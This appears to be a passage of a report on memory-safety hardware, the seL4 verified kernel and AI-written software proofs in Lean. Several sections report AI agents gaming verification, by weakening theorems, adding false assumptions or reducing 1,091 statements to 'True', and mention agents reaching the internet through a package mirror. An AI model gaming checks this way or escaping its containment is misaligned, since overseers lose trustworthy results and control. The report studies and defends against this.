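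CHERI can also divide a program into compartments that interact only through capabilities. Without compartments, an attacker who compromises a library (a piece of reused code) can tamper with all the program's data, which Chisnall sums up as "Game Over". A library in a compartment can reach only what the rest of the program gave it, which could limit the damage from malicious packages. Unlike the bounds checks, compartments take more than recompiling, because someone has to decide where they begin and end.

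Few people can buy a computer with CHERI. CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) finds that most users are still evaluating the technology, building prototypes or running early pilots. The obstacles it lists include a limited supply of production chips and weak commercial demand. CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Products* lists only one finished chip, ICENI, which SCI Semiconductor makes for small devices. ICENI runs at up to 250 MHz, according to CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), whose author co-founded SCI Semiconductor. *CHERI Products* also lists processor designs, development boards and versions of Linux and seL4, but no phone, server or AI chip.

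Larger machines exist as prototypes. Arm, whose processor designs are in most phones, produced a desktop system called Morello for companies and universities to evaluate. The CHERI Research Centre in Cambridge runs its website on a Morello machine. In March 2026 the non-profit lowRISC published an open design that can run Linux, also for evaluation (*CHERI-Mocha memory safe compute subsystem is now open*, lowRISC, 2026).

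### Apple's memory tags

Apple already sells large numbers of devices with hardware protection against memory errors. It introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement with the iPhone 17 in September 2025 and later brought it to Macs with the M5 chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Apple M5 memory exploit discovered using Anthropic AI*, the system gives each 16-byte piece of protected memory a 4-bit tag, and a pointer has to carry the matching tag. If the tags differ, the processor blocks the access and the operating system can close the program.

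Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes how memory tagging stops the two common errors. Neighbouring buffers get different tags, so an overflow from one into the next fails. When the system reuses memory, it changes the tag, so an old pointer no longer matches. Apple also stores different types of data in separate regions, which makes it harder for an attacker to place a useful object where they need it.

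A 4-bit tag has 16 possible values, so a stray pointer to distant memory has about a 1 in 16 chance of matching. An exploit that needs three such matches would succeed about once in 4,096 attempts, and most failures would cause a crash and leave a record. These odds hold only if the tags stay secret. Apple notes that researchers had used side channels to get around an earlier form of memory tagging on Google's Pixel phones, and says it designed its own chips so that tags don't affect timing in this way.

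Apple's own security researchers spent five years attacking the system. They tried to rebuild exploits that spyware companies had used against iPhones, substituting new flaws where necessary, but could not get any of them to work. Apple acknowledged that the system misses some errors, such as an overflow within a single buffer, where the tag is the same throughout. It called these errors extremely rare and claimed only that attacks would become much more expensive.

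### An exploit in six days

In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public exploit of the macOS kernel on a machine with this protection. Bruce Dang found the flaws on 25 April, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. It gives an ordinary user root access on an M5 Mac. Mythos Preview helped to find the flaws and write the exploit. It was quick to find the flaws because they belonged to known types. Calif says the model would have had difficulty getting past the new protection on its own, and that the human experts contributed most to this step.

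*Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) reports that the exploit combines two flaws in the code that connects a Mac to file servers. In the first, the kernel treats one type of data as another. In the second, it returns a buffer it never filled, which reveals what that memory held before. Apple fixed both in macOS 26.6.

The weakness here is incomplete coverage. In the second flaw, the kernel reads only its own buffer, with the correct tag, so the hardware detects no mismatch. The result does not show that Calif guessed tags, and Calif does not mention doing so in either of its accounts. AI makes incomplete coverage a bigger problem by giving attackers more flaws to choose from. Suppose, for illustration, that one memory flaw in 100 can be exploited despite a protection. An attacker with 10 flaws has about a 10% chance of having at least one that works, and an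 attacker with 300 has about a 95% chance. Calif reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple between March and late July.

Apple's claim about cost also looks weaker than it did in 2025, since a small team built an exploit in less than a week. But the team were specialists using a model that few people could use, and their exploit required access to the machine, whereas iPhone spyware usually has to get in from outside first. The protection may still be a serious obstacle for attackers without such expertise or such a model.

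Calif attacked a Mac, so its result is not direct evidence about CHERI. Unlike the Mac's protection, CHERI's bounds checks don't rely on a secret that an attacker could guess or leak. In the first flaw, the kernel treats a number that the attacker can influence as a pointer. CHERI should block that, since the number would have no validity bit. It would probably not stop the kernel from returning the unfilled buffer, which is within bounds, although an attacker couldn't turn any addresses found there back into working pointers. Timing leaks in CHERI hardware remain a subject of research, and a Rowhammer attack that changed the stored bounds or validity bits would undermine the checks.

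### What stays open

A program with no memory errors can still make the wrong decision because of a flaw in its logic. *Who needs permissions and the orange dot that never lit* (Tsytsarkin, 2026) describes such a flaw in Apple's audio software. An app that wanted to record had to identify itself to a system service, which accepted whatever identity the app supplied. An app that claimed to be the service itself could record from the microphone even after the user had refused permission. On one version of the system, the orange light that indicates recording stayed off. Apple fixed the flaw in August 2026.

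This attack works without any pointer going out of bounds, so neither Rust nor memory tags would have stopped it. The service was a confused deputy, and a capability design could have prevented the attack. If the right to record were an unforgeable reference that the system gave an app only after the user agreed, an app couldn't gain that right by giving a false identity. But the code that hands out the reference could also have a logic error.

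None of these measures stops a thief who logs in with a stolen password. Least authority helps only by limiting what each account can do. If the administrator of a hospital's appointment system can't open patient records, neither can a thief with that administrator's password.

Permissions can also be wrong from the start, as they were for the agents' shared account on OpenAI's package mirror. Capabilities make it easy to give each agent read access to one list of packages and nothing else. But the processor enforces whatever permissions a developer sets, and a developer in a hurry can just as easily grant access to the whole server.

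## What does it mean to prove an operating system correct?

In an operating system built on capabilities, the kernel records which capabilities each program holds, so a mistake in the kernel can give any program access to everything. Testing and review find many such mistakes but can't show that none are left. In 2009 Heiser and twelve co-authors published a computer-checked proof that the C code of one small kernel, seL4, always behaves as its specification requires. To their knowledge, this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

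### What seL4 does

seL4 is a microkernel and provides only what other programs can't safely provide for themselves. It gives each program its own memory, shares out processor time, passes messages between programs, and alerts a driver when its device needs attention.

Even memory is managed mostly outside the kernel. A conventional kernel takes memory from a common pool when a program requests something new, such as a process, and a hostile program can repeat such requests until the pool is empty. seL4 has no such pool. At start-up it gives the first program capabilities for all the free memory, and that program divides the memory among the others. Heiser explains that a program must supply memory from its own share for anything it has the kernel create, so it can't use up another program's memory.

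Leaving so much out also made the proof feasible. According to Heiser, the work of verifying a program grows with the square of the length of its specification. At that rate, a kernel with a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times as much work to verify.

### Refinement, with a toy example

The central theorem about seL4 is that its code refines its specification, which means that the specification allows every behaviour of the code. The invented function below decides which of three programs runs next. `ready[i]` is true if program i has work to do, and program 0 is an idle program that does nothing.

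```c
int choose(void) {
    for (int i = 3; i >= 1; i--)
        if (ready[i]) return i;
    return 0;
}
```

Its specification has two parts:

- The function returns the number of a program from 1 to 3 that is ready, or 0 if none of them is.
- It always finishes, reads only entries of `ready` that exist, and changes nothing else in memory.

The proof covers each path through the code. If the function returns inside the loop, the test on that line has just succeeded, so program i is ready, and i is between 1 and 3. If it reaches the last line, all three tests have failed, so no program is ready and 0 is the right answer. The loop runs at most three times because i falls by one each time. The function reads entries 1 to 3, which exist as long as `ready` has at least four entries (array indices in C start at 0), and it changes only its own variable i.

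If the programmer had reserved only three entries, the proof would fail, because entry 3 would lie outside the array. Tests might well miss this mistake, since the memory just after the array often contains something harmless.

When several programs are ready to run, the specification allows the code to choose any of them, and the code always picks the one with the highest number. The code still refines the specification, because refinement only requires that the code do nothing the specification rules out.

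Someone could test this function completely, because three programs give only eight combinations. But a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. A proof covers all of them, while testing them at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

A kernel also remembers things from one call to the next, so researchers compare the code with the specification step by step. Let R(s, a) mean that state s of the code corresponds to state a of the specification. They have to prove that

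if R(s, a) holds and the code can go from s to s′, then the specification allows a step from a to some a′ for which R(s′, a′) holds.

If the starting states correspond, the states after one step correspond too, and so do the states after any number of steps.

Most of the work goes into proving invariants, which are facts that must be true before and after every call. For example, the kernel keeps waiting programs in a list where each entry points to the next and the previous one. The researchers must prove that the code for adding an entry leaves these pointers correct, and that nothing else in the kernel damages them. About 80% of the properties in the original proof were about preserving invariants.

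In the seL4 proof, programs that run on the kernel may do anything to the parts of the machine they can access. The theorem therefore covers malicious programs without anyone having to anticipate their attacks.

### From the specification to the machine code

Heiser and the other developers connected the specification to the code in two stages. The abstract specification describes the effect of every call to the kernel and is about a third as long as the C code. A more detailed version adds the data structures and algorithms. The developers generated it from a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and then wrote the C code by hand to make it fast. They proved that the C code refines the detailed version and that the detailed version refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

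People guided these proofs, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step. The program rejects any proof that contains a mistake, so a human error can lead to a false theorem only if Isabelle/HOL itself has a flaw.

The proof is about C code, but processors run machine code, and the compilers that translate between them make mistakes. GCC, which the kernel's developers use, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) includes a fix for a case in which GCC 14.2 mistranslated the call that a program uses to give up its turn on the processor. For some processors, automated tools remove the need to trust the compiler by checking that the kernel's machine code matches the meaning that the proof gives to the C code.

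### Isolation, and on which processors

A kernel could follow its specification perfectly and still be insecure if the specification allowed programs to interfere with one another. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that the researchers therefore proved three security properties of the abstract specification: without authorisation, no program can violate the integrity or confidentiality of another program's data, or the availability of that program's resources. These properties were much easier to prove for the short specification than for the code, and refinement then guarantees that they hold for the code too.

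Klein, Andronick and colleagues point out in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that confidentiality needs extra care. Suppose programs 2 and 3 are both ready in the toy function, and a new version of the code picks 3 if a secret bit is 1 and 2 if it is 0. The specification allows both choices, so refinement holds, but anyone who can see which program runs learns the bit. A proof of confidentiality must also rule out choices that depend on secrets.

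The proofs apply only to particular versions of the kernel. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later results from its *seL4 News*. The machine-code results come from *The seL4 verification project*, an overview by Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group that created seL4.

| Processor and version of seL4 | C code follows the specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches the C code |
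|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, as a hypervisor | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, as a hypervisor | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V (an open processor design) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, with strict limits on processor time | Yes, since 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | Yes, except a shortcut for common messages | No | No |
| Any processor, using several cores | No | No | No |

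A typical cloud server uses an x86 processor with many cores and runs virtual machines, and none of seL4's proofs covers that combination. The x86 hypervisor version of seL4 has a small kernel, but its hypervisor is unverified. The July 2026 release fixed a critical flaw in this version that had been present in three earlier releases. The flaw allowed a malicious virtual machine, working with the program that manages it, to run its own code in kernel mode.

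### What the proof cost

The original kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. Heiser now puts the verified part at 8,500 lines of C and the proof at 200,000 lines, or about 24 lines of proof for each line of code. He writes that the work took 11 person-years, which is fewer than 800 lines of code per person per year, excluding the tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The figure of 20 person-years that is sometimes given may include them.

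Klein and colleagues estimate that this was cheaper than traditional certification of highly critical software, but about five times as expensive as good ordinary engineering for embedded systems. Costs continue after the first proof because changes to verified code can require changes to the proof. By 2026 the proofs had grown to well over a million lines. People wrote the original proof by hand, so its cost is a poor guide to what a similar proof would cost with capable AI.

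### What the proofs assume

A theorem about seL4 holds for a real machine only if the machine satisfies the theorem's assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions, most of which concern the interface between the kernel and the hardware.

The proofs assume that the processor does what its official description requires. A manufacturing fault, a Rowhammer attack or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory can make this assumption false. Arm and RISC-V processors now have mathematical descriptions of their instructions, which the proofs can use, but nobody guarantees that a given chip follows its description.

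They also assume that about 340 lines of assembly language (on Arm) are correct. These lines mainly switch between the kernel and other programs and control hardware such as the caches, which keep copies of recently used data close to the processor. In July 2026 the Foundation announced that this assumption had failed. A program could ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on memory that no longer had an assigned address. The kernel did not check for this, and the resulting error crashed the whole machine. The flaw was in every earlier release for 32-bit Arm except the hypervisor version, so it affected the version with the most complete proofs.

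The Foundation rated the flaw critical, although only a program with the authority to rearrange memory could trigger it. The two standard toolkits for building seL4 systems don't give components that authority. In 2009 Heiser and the other developers wrote that the kernel could never crash "as long as our assumptions hold". That remains true, but the flaw could still crash a machine.

Another 1,200 lines of code start the kernel and bring it into a consistent initial state. The proofs apply only after this code has finished running. The researchers proved the design of an earlier version correct, but they have not proved the current code correct.

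Devices are harder because many can write to memory without going through the processor (direct memory access, or DMA). A network card uses DMA to deliver incoming data. If a faulty or malicious driver gives the card the wrong address, the card can overwrite the kernel, and no check in the kernel's code will stop it. An IOMMU can confine the card to certain parts of memory, but none of the kernel's verified versions covers the IOMMU. The system's builder must therefore verify the drivers of such devices, do without the devices, or rely on an IOMMU without proof. Graphics cards pose the same problem, as the Rowhammer attacks of April 2026 showed.

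The proofs also depend on logic and on the checking software. Only a small part of Isabelle/HOL must be correct, and a separate checker can confirm its results. The Foundation advises anyone who doubts the proofs to worry about the hardware assumptions instead, and after the events of July that advice seems right.

Finally, the specification may not describe what people want. In the toy example, if program 3 is always ready, programs 1 and 2 never run. The specification allows this, so the proof still succeeds. A better specification would require every ready program to get a turn within a certain time, and the code would not satisfy it.

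The proof shows that the code matches its specification, so any bug in the specification is also in the code. The developers acknowledged this in 2009, but replied that the specification is shorter and simpler than the code, so people can find its mistakes more easily, and that it excludes whole classes of error, such as buffer overflows. The security proofs also help, because they check the specification against properties that users care about, though only those that someone thought to write down.

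### Has the proof held up?

The seL4 Foundation reports that, since the proof was finished in 2009, nobody has found verified code that departed from its specification. The Foundation runs hundreds of tests for every change to the code. It has an interest in this claim, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, so anyone with a counterexample could publish it. Since 2009, people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel.

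A similar result from outside the project concerns CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. Researchers spent about six years of processor time running random tests on it. In early 2011, its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find bugs that produced wrong code.

Attackers will probably concentrate on the parts that the proofs leave out. For the seL4 17.0.0 release, the developers audited the unproved code in verified versions of the kernel. The seL4 Foundation says that Anthropic reported a number of the issues fixed in that release.

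### Leaks through timing

The confidentiality proof covers information that passes through the kernel's memory but not information that leaks through timing. Suppose a spy program and its victim take turns on the same processor. The spy fills a cache with its own data, then on its next turn measures how long each piece takes to read. If a read is slow, the victim's data has probably pushed that piece out of the cache, and the spy can infer which part of memory the victim used. If the part used depended on a secret key, the spy has learned something about the key, even though the kernel never let it read the victim's memory.

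Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes an attempt to close such leaks, called time protection. The kernel takes three measures:

- It divides the larger caches so that each program has its own part.
- When it switches between programs, it resets the small caches and other hidden records inside the processor core.
- It starts the next program only after a fixed time, because the reset can take longer when the previous program has changed more data.

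For example, if a reset takes between 2 and 10 microseconds, the kernel always waits 10. The drawbacks are lost time at every switch and a smaller cache for each program.

Researchers built time protection for seL4 and tested it on Arm and x86 processors in 2019, and later adapted it to RISC-V. By 2023 they had a formal definition of it. In July 2026 they were still working on the proof for the abstract specification and on extending that proof to the C code. The proof needs a new kind of agreement with chip designers, because the official descriptions of processors deliberately leave out timing. Designers would have to state which hidden parts of the chip can affect timing and give the kernel a way to divide or reset them.

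Communication makes the problem harder. Suppose the kernel should provide a one-way link that lets program S send data to program T but not the reverse. S writes its data into memory that both can read. T's reads change what is in the cache, which S can detect by timing its own access to the same memory. T can therefore send S a message by choosing what to read. Copying the data to separate memory prevents this but is slow, and reserving part of the cache for shared data wastes space. Sison's group is now experimenting with a RISC-V processor whose cache can reset one part without disturbing the others. An optical link between two machines avoids this particular leak because they share no cache.

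### The helicopter test

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested seL4 in its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Engineers divided its mission computer's software into separate components running on seL4. They kept critical functions such as flight planning apart from older and proprietary software, which ran in Linux virtual machines.

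A red team, a group of experts hired to attack the system, had broken into earlier versions of the programme's vehicles. For the new test, the team received root access to a Linux virtual machine, as if it had broken in from outside. This was a better starting position than most real attackers would have. According to Klein and colleagues, the team could not break out of the virtual machine or disrupt the rest of the system.

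In 2021 DARPA also invited visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON to "steal this drone". Heiser reports that none of them compromised the seL4-based system. That is weaker evidence, since visitors have only a few days and little reason to use up a valuable exploit.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a system is secure, as Klein and colleagues acknowledge. The more skilled the attackers, the more reassuring their failure is. Suppose that before the test there was a 50% chance that the helicopter had an exploitable flaw, and that the red team would find such a flaw 60% of the time. After the team fails, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 29%. If the team would find a flaw only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 47%. The red team's earlier successes suggest that it was competent. But we can infer little from them about how a much better attacker would do, and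 some AI systems are now much better than most human experts at finding flaws.

Attacking a system that has a proof is still useful, because attacks test the real machine, including its hardware, unproved code and configuration. The proof covers every possible input, but only in a mathematical model of the machine. The cache flaw on 32-bit Arm came from a wrong assumption that neither the proof nor attacks exposed for a long time.

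### A verified kernel and a verified system

Andronick, one of the researchers behind the proofs, warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* against several misunderstandings. Downloading seL4 doesn't guarantee a verified kernel, because many versions have no proof. Even a system built on a verified version doesn't necessarily isolate its components, because seL4 will let two programs write to each other's memory if the system's designer permits it. The project does have a verified program that sets up the system to match a written description of the intended permissions, but that description can be wrong.

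A proof of the kernel also doesn't show that the programs running on it work. Someone who wants to verify those programs can't yet rely fully on the existing theorems about the kernel. Sison points out that the researchers haven't proved quite what a developer would expect from reading seL4's manual.

The difficulty is with calls that have to wait. Suppose program A asks the kernel for the next message from program B, but B has not sent one. The kernel puts A to sleep and runs other programs, which may make hundreds of calls before B sends the message and A wakes up. The existing proof shows that the kernel handles each of these calls according to its specification, but A's developer needs a theorem about the whole sequence, stating that A will wake up with B's message. Sison knows of no solution for calls that wait for other programs, and his group is working on one. Other researchers are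 verifying LionsOS, a set of small operating-system components for seL4, most under 500 lines long. Heiser expects the verification to finish in 2027.

The kernel limits what an attacker can do after taking over a program, even if that program is unverified. Suppose a company runs an AI agent in a Linux virtual machine on seL4, using a single-core 64-bit Arm machine. A gateway program holds a password and fetches approved packages for the agent through a separate network driver, and a log program records each request. The table applies if the proofs' assumptions hold and the company has set the permissions correctly.

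| What the attacker controls | What the attacker gains | What seL4 still prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's Linux virtual machine, with root access | Everything in that virtual machine, and the ability to send requests to the gateway | Reading the password, changing the log, using the network directly |
| The gateway | The password and the use of the network | Changing earlier entries in the log |
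| The log program | The record of requests | Reading the password, using the network |

In this arrangement, any of the 948 Linux exploits that OpenAI's agents built in autumn 2026 would give the attacker only what the first row describes, root access to a Linux system that contains only the agent's own work.

The gateway is the weak point. If a flaw in it lets the agent send any request, the agent can reach the internet, much as OpenAI's agents did through Artifactory. seL4 still delivers each message from the agent to the gateway as the kernel's specification requires, and every theorem about the kernel remains true.

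## Can AI make proofs of software cheap enough to use widely?

Engineers could also prove the gateway correct, but writing such a proof by hand is slow, as it was for seL4. In 2026, AI agents did most of the proof writing in several large projects. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that start-ups such as Axiom and laboratories including Anthropic and OpenAI hope to verify much of the world's software this way.

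### Why nobody has to trust the prover

Most of the recent projects use Lean, a language for writing programs and mathematics. Like Isabelle/HOL, it comes with a small program that checks every step of a proof, whoever wrote it. An agent can therefore guess and retry thousands of times, and its failed attempts waste only computing time.

Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, describe a bug that shows what this checking achieves. It was in code for FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that should resist quantum computers. One function compares two lists of 16-bit numbers and should return 255 if they are equal and 0 if they differ:

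1. It combines all the differences into one number, d, which is 0 only if the lists are equal.
2. It subtracts 1. If d was 0, the result wraps around to the largest 32-bit number. Otherwise it lies between 0 and 65,534.
3. It shifts the result right by 8 bits, which divides it by 256 and drops the remainder, and returns the last 8 bits.

The shift should be 16 bits. If one list contains only 0 and the other only 1, then d is 1, and the function correctly returns 0. But if the lists contain 0 and 65,535, step 2 gives 65,534, step 3 gives 255, and the function reports that the lists are equal. Tests with small differences would pass. The theorem covers every pair of lists of the same length, so the faulty function has no valid proof. After the researchers corrected the shift, their tools proved the theorem automatically.

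### What the checker cannot see

The checker confirms that a proof establishes its theorem, but not that the theorem is the right one. Ho and colleagues found that AI models still try to cheat by weakening the theorem or adding false assumptions. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, EasyProver, that blocks this. It fixes the theorem before the agent starts, rejects any proof that contains "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean, and allows only assumptions from an approved list.

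These rules don't help if the theorem was already wrong when the agent received it. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used agents to translate the verified C compiler CompCert from Rocq, another proof checker, into Lean. The first audit found that 1,091 theorem statements had been reduced to the single word "True". A proof of "True" always succeeds, so the automatic checks during translation had not revealed the problem.

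Another translated theorem had lost two of its conditions, which made it false. Agents trying to prove it found a counterexample, and the theorem was repaired. Failed proofs tend to reveal when a theorem claims too much, but people have to read a theorem to notice that it claims too little, because such a theorem is easy to prove.

### Signal's encryption in four weeks

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that proves properties of compiled programs. DeepMind's researchers applied it to libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same encryption protocol as Signal.

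Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that agents first described in Lean how a 64-bit Arm processor and Linux processes behave. People and agents then specified what libsignal's cryptography should guarantee, and the reasoning about the protocol took about 1.2 million lines. Agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to connect the compiled instructions to these descriptions. Because the theorems are about the compiled file, they hold even if the compiler made a mistake.

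The project took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), and human experts reviewed every specification. The theorems cover how two users set up a shared key and how the app keeps changing keys during a conversation. One guarantee is that a thief who briefly gets into a phone and copies its current keys can't use them to read earlier messages, or messages sent after the keys are renewed.

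Libnanews' *Signal* describes the proof's limits. About 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description must be correct for the theorems to mean what they should, which is one trusted line for every 250 lines of checked proof. The low-level cryptographic components appear only as contracts stating what each should do, and the proof assumes that they do it. The result also doesn't cover the whole Signal app or every phone.

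To test the system, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. The specifications therefore rule out at least these two bugs, which theorems reduced to "True" could not do. This test is weaker evidence about other kinds of bug, because the researchers knew in advance what they were looking for. The analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of the code it covered.

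Four weeks is impressive, but Google declined to say what the work cost, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026). The article also reports that the researchers acknowledged a head start from earlier proofs about smaller parts of Signal's code. Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind sees "a long distance to go" before the method works for all software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*.

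### A few dollars per line

Microsoft has published the cost of verifying the kind of low-level cryptography that DeepMind assumed to be correct. Ho and colleagues verified Rust code that engineers had written for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows. A tool called Aeneas translates the code into Lean. For example, a Rust function that changes a number in memory becomes a Lean function that takes the old number and returns the new one. Rust's ownership rules make this translation possible, and the proof doesn't have to deal with pointers.

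Agents then prove that the translated code does what a public standard requires. The project covers 16,680 lines of Rust with about 237,000 lines of Lean, or about 14 for each line of Rust. The core specifications, which people have to check most carefully, take up only 2,827 lines. Just under half of the Rust code belongs to experimental versions of algorithms that Microsoft doesn't distribute with SymCrypt.

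Ho and colleagues estimate that verification costs "a few dollars per line of Rust code", though the cost varies widely between algorithms. The figure seems to cover AI model fees but not the experts' time. At $3 per line, the whole project would cost about $50,000.

Verification is also getting faster and cheaper. Early in the project, one part of ML-KEM, a post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys, took about six months to verify. By September 2026, an agent could specify, write and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. Of the models tested on seven hard proofs, only Claude Opus 5 completed each in a single session, and it was about 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.8.

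Some of these proofs need substantial mathematics. ML-KEM fills a list with random numbers below 3,329 by drawing numbers from 0 to 4,095 and discarding those that are too large. About 81% of draws succeed, so the list normally fills quickly, but it is not obvious that it will always fill. The process that generates the random numbers would eventually repeat itself, and other researchers had shown that the repeating sequence must contain enough numbers below 3,329. An agent turned this argument into a 1,400-line proof in less than an hour.

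The project found only minor flaws in the code that Microsoft already used, and others had independently found at least two of them through testing or an audit. For code that many experts have examined, the main benefit of a proof is probably the assurance that no such flaws remain. Verified code can also be fast. The verified version of ML-KEM encrypts and decrypts keys 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as Microsoft's older C version, although the verified version of SHA-2, a common method of computing digital fingerprints, is about 40% slower.

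### A compiler and a kernel

CompCert4Lean involved a much larger program. One expert directed the agents, which completed all 4,908 recorded proofs, and the port took about six weeks. The first verified version of CompCert, which was much smaller, had taken about three person-years. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents gave technical direction, and most of the rest concerned organising the work. The agents used at least 83.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), though most of these came from material they read repeatedly.

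The agents had an advantage because they could consult the existing Rocq proofs, but they also did some new work. In a later experiment, an agent had 24 hours to improve the compiler while keeping its correctness theorem intact. Programs compiled with the improved Lean version ran 11.7% faster than those compiled with the original CompCert. In the same time, the agent gained only 2.3% with the Rocq version. The agent made only one attempt with each version, so the difference could be partly luck, but both results show that an agent can change verified code and repair the proof.

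Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports a smaller gain on a proof with less to copy from. With AI, a researcher verified part of the compiler for Move, a programming language for digital contracts, in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. People still had to find the new proof strategies.

The most direct evidence for operating systems comes from seL4. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on existing seL4 proofs and tested them on other theorems from the same project. At each point in a proof, the model suggests 128 next steps. Isabelle/HOL tries them, other tools discard those that lead to a false statement, and the search continues from the most promising ones.

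The best model proved 77.6% of the theorems, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer, an older automatic tool. But it did best on short proofs. The theorems it proved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs, and it proved about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than 10 lines. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested another small model on 660 theorems from parts of seL4 that seL4's developers consider important. The model proved 51.67% of them.

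Both tests are easier than verifying a new kernel, because the model receives a correct theorem and a library of useful earlier results. People had also already found the invariants, which was much of the original work. But the tested models are small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. The scores could therefore overstate or understate what the best systems can do.

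### What would 30 million lines cost?

Linux has roughly 30 million lines of code. At $3 per line, a proof would cost $90 million, which a large technology company could easily afford. Participants in forum debates have mentioned a figure of $16 billion. The table compares both figures with two other calculations, assuming that a person-year costs $250,000.

| Basis | Cost per line | Cost of 30 million lines |
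|---|---|---|
| SymCrypt's rate, taken as $3 | $3 | $90 million |
| seL4's rate, with 11 person-years for 8,500 lines | about $320 | about $10 billion |
| The figure from forum debates | about $530 | $16 billion |
| SymCrypt's rate, if total cost grows with the square of length | about $5,400 | about $160 billion |

The $16 billion figure is therefore a reasonable estimate if people write the proofs by hand. With AI, the cost could be far lower. But the $90 million figure assumes that each line of a huge program costs no more to verify than a line of SymCrypt, which is doubtful.

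The last row uses Heiser's rule that the work grows with the square of the specification's length, and assumes that specifications grow in proportion to code. Linux is about 1,800 times as long as the verified part of SymCrypt, so each line of Linux would cost about 1,800 times as much to verify. This is probably too pessimistic, because engineers can verify some parts of Linux separately. The cost of the proof depends largely on how well they can divide the system.

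These totals include little for writing specifications. If Linux needed as many lines of core specification per line of code as SymCrypt, people would have to review about 5 million lines. At an assumed 100 lines a day and 220 working days a year, that would take about 230 person-years and cost $58 million. This estimate is optimistic because SymCrypt's specifications closely follow published standards, so a reviewer can compare the two. Most of Linux's internal functions have no such standard, so somebody would first have to decide what each one should do.

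### Why kernels and drivers are harder

A cryptographic function usually takes data, computes a result and returns it, and nothing else changes its data in the meantime. By contrast, a kernel handles requests from many programs at once, often on several processor cores that share memory.

If two cores each execute 10 steps on shared data, the steps can interleave in 184,756 orders. With three cores, there are more than 5 trillion. A proof can cover these orders without checking each one, but it needs invariants that hold wherever one core might interrupt another. Programmers can easily overlook such an interruption, as with the cash machine that checks a balance and updates it later. Even seL4 has no proof for a version that uses several cores.

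Microsoft's method can't yet handle kernels and drivers. They depend on concurrency, raw pointers (plain memory addresses without Rust's usual guarantees) and unsafe Rust, but Ho and colleagues state that Aeneas doesn't support the first two and has only limited support for unsafe Rust. Linux is also written mostly in C, so engineers would have to rewrite it in Rust or use a method that handles C pointers directly. AlphaProof Code avoids the language problem by working on compiled code, but libsignal is still much simpler than a kernel.

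A proof about a driver also needs a description of the device. For SymCrypt, the researchers described 133 operations, mostly special processor instructions. They based the descriptions largely on the manufacturers' manuals and could test most of them on real processors. Each network or graphics card needs its own description, and the card can change memory while the driver is running. If the manual is wrong, the theorem about the driver may not hold for the real device.

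Even simple programs without concurrency can be difficult to verify. EasyProver solved 597 of 600 problems in an established set of software proofs. But when Ganguly and colleagues generated 2,000 harder statements about short Rust programs, it proved only 52.7% of them within 30 minutes each. More time and better models would presumably raise this figure, but the result makes it seem less plausible that proofs will cost the same for every line of code.

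For now, AI proofs seem best suited to small programs that a verified kernel keeps apart, such as the components of LionsOS. At SymCrypt's rate, a proof for 500 lines would cost $1,500 in model fees. Even if the proof for a driver of that length cost 100 times as much, the manufacturer could spread the $150,000 over every device it sold.

### Flaws beneath and beside a proof

Cheaper proofs will cover more code, but each will still rely on assumptions it does not check. In seL4's case, the GCC mistake broke an assumption about the compiler, and the cache flaw of 2026 broke an assumption about the code that controls the hardware.

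A program written in Lean also depends on Lean's own software. CompCert4Lean has a theorem about a mathematical function that turns C programs into machine instructions. Running this function requires the Lean compiler, an ordinary C compiler and the Lean runtime, a library that handles memory and other basic tasks. Wang and colleagues list all three as trusted. If the runtime corrupted memory during a compilation, the running program might not compute the function in the theorem, and its output could be wrong even though the theorem was true.

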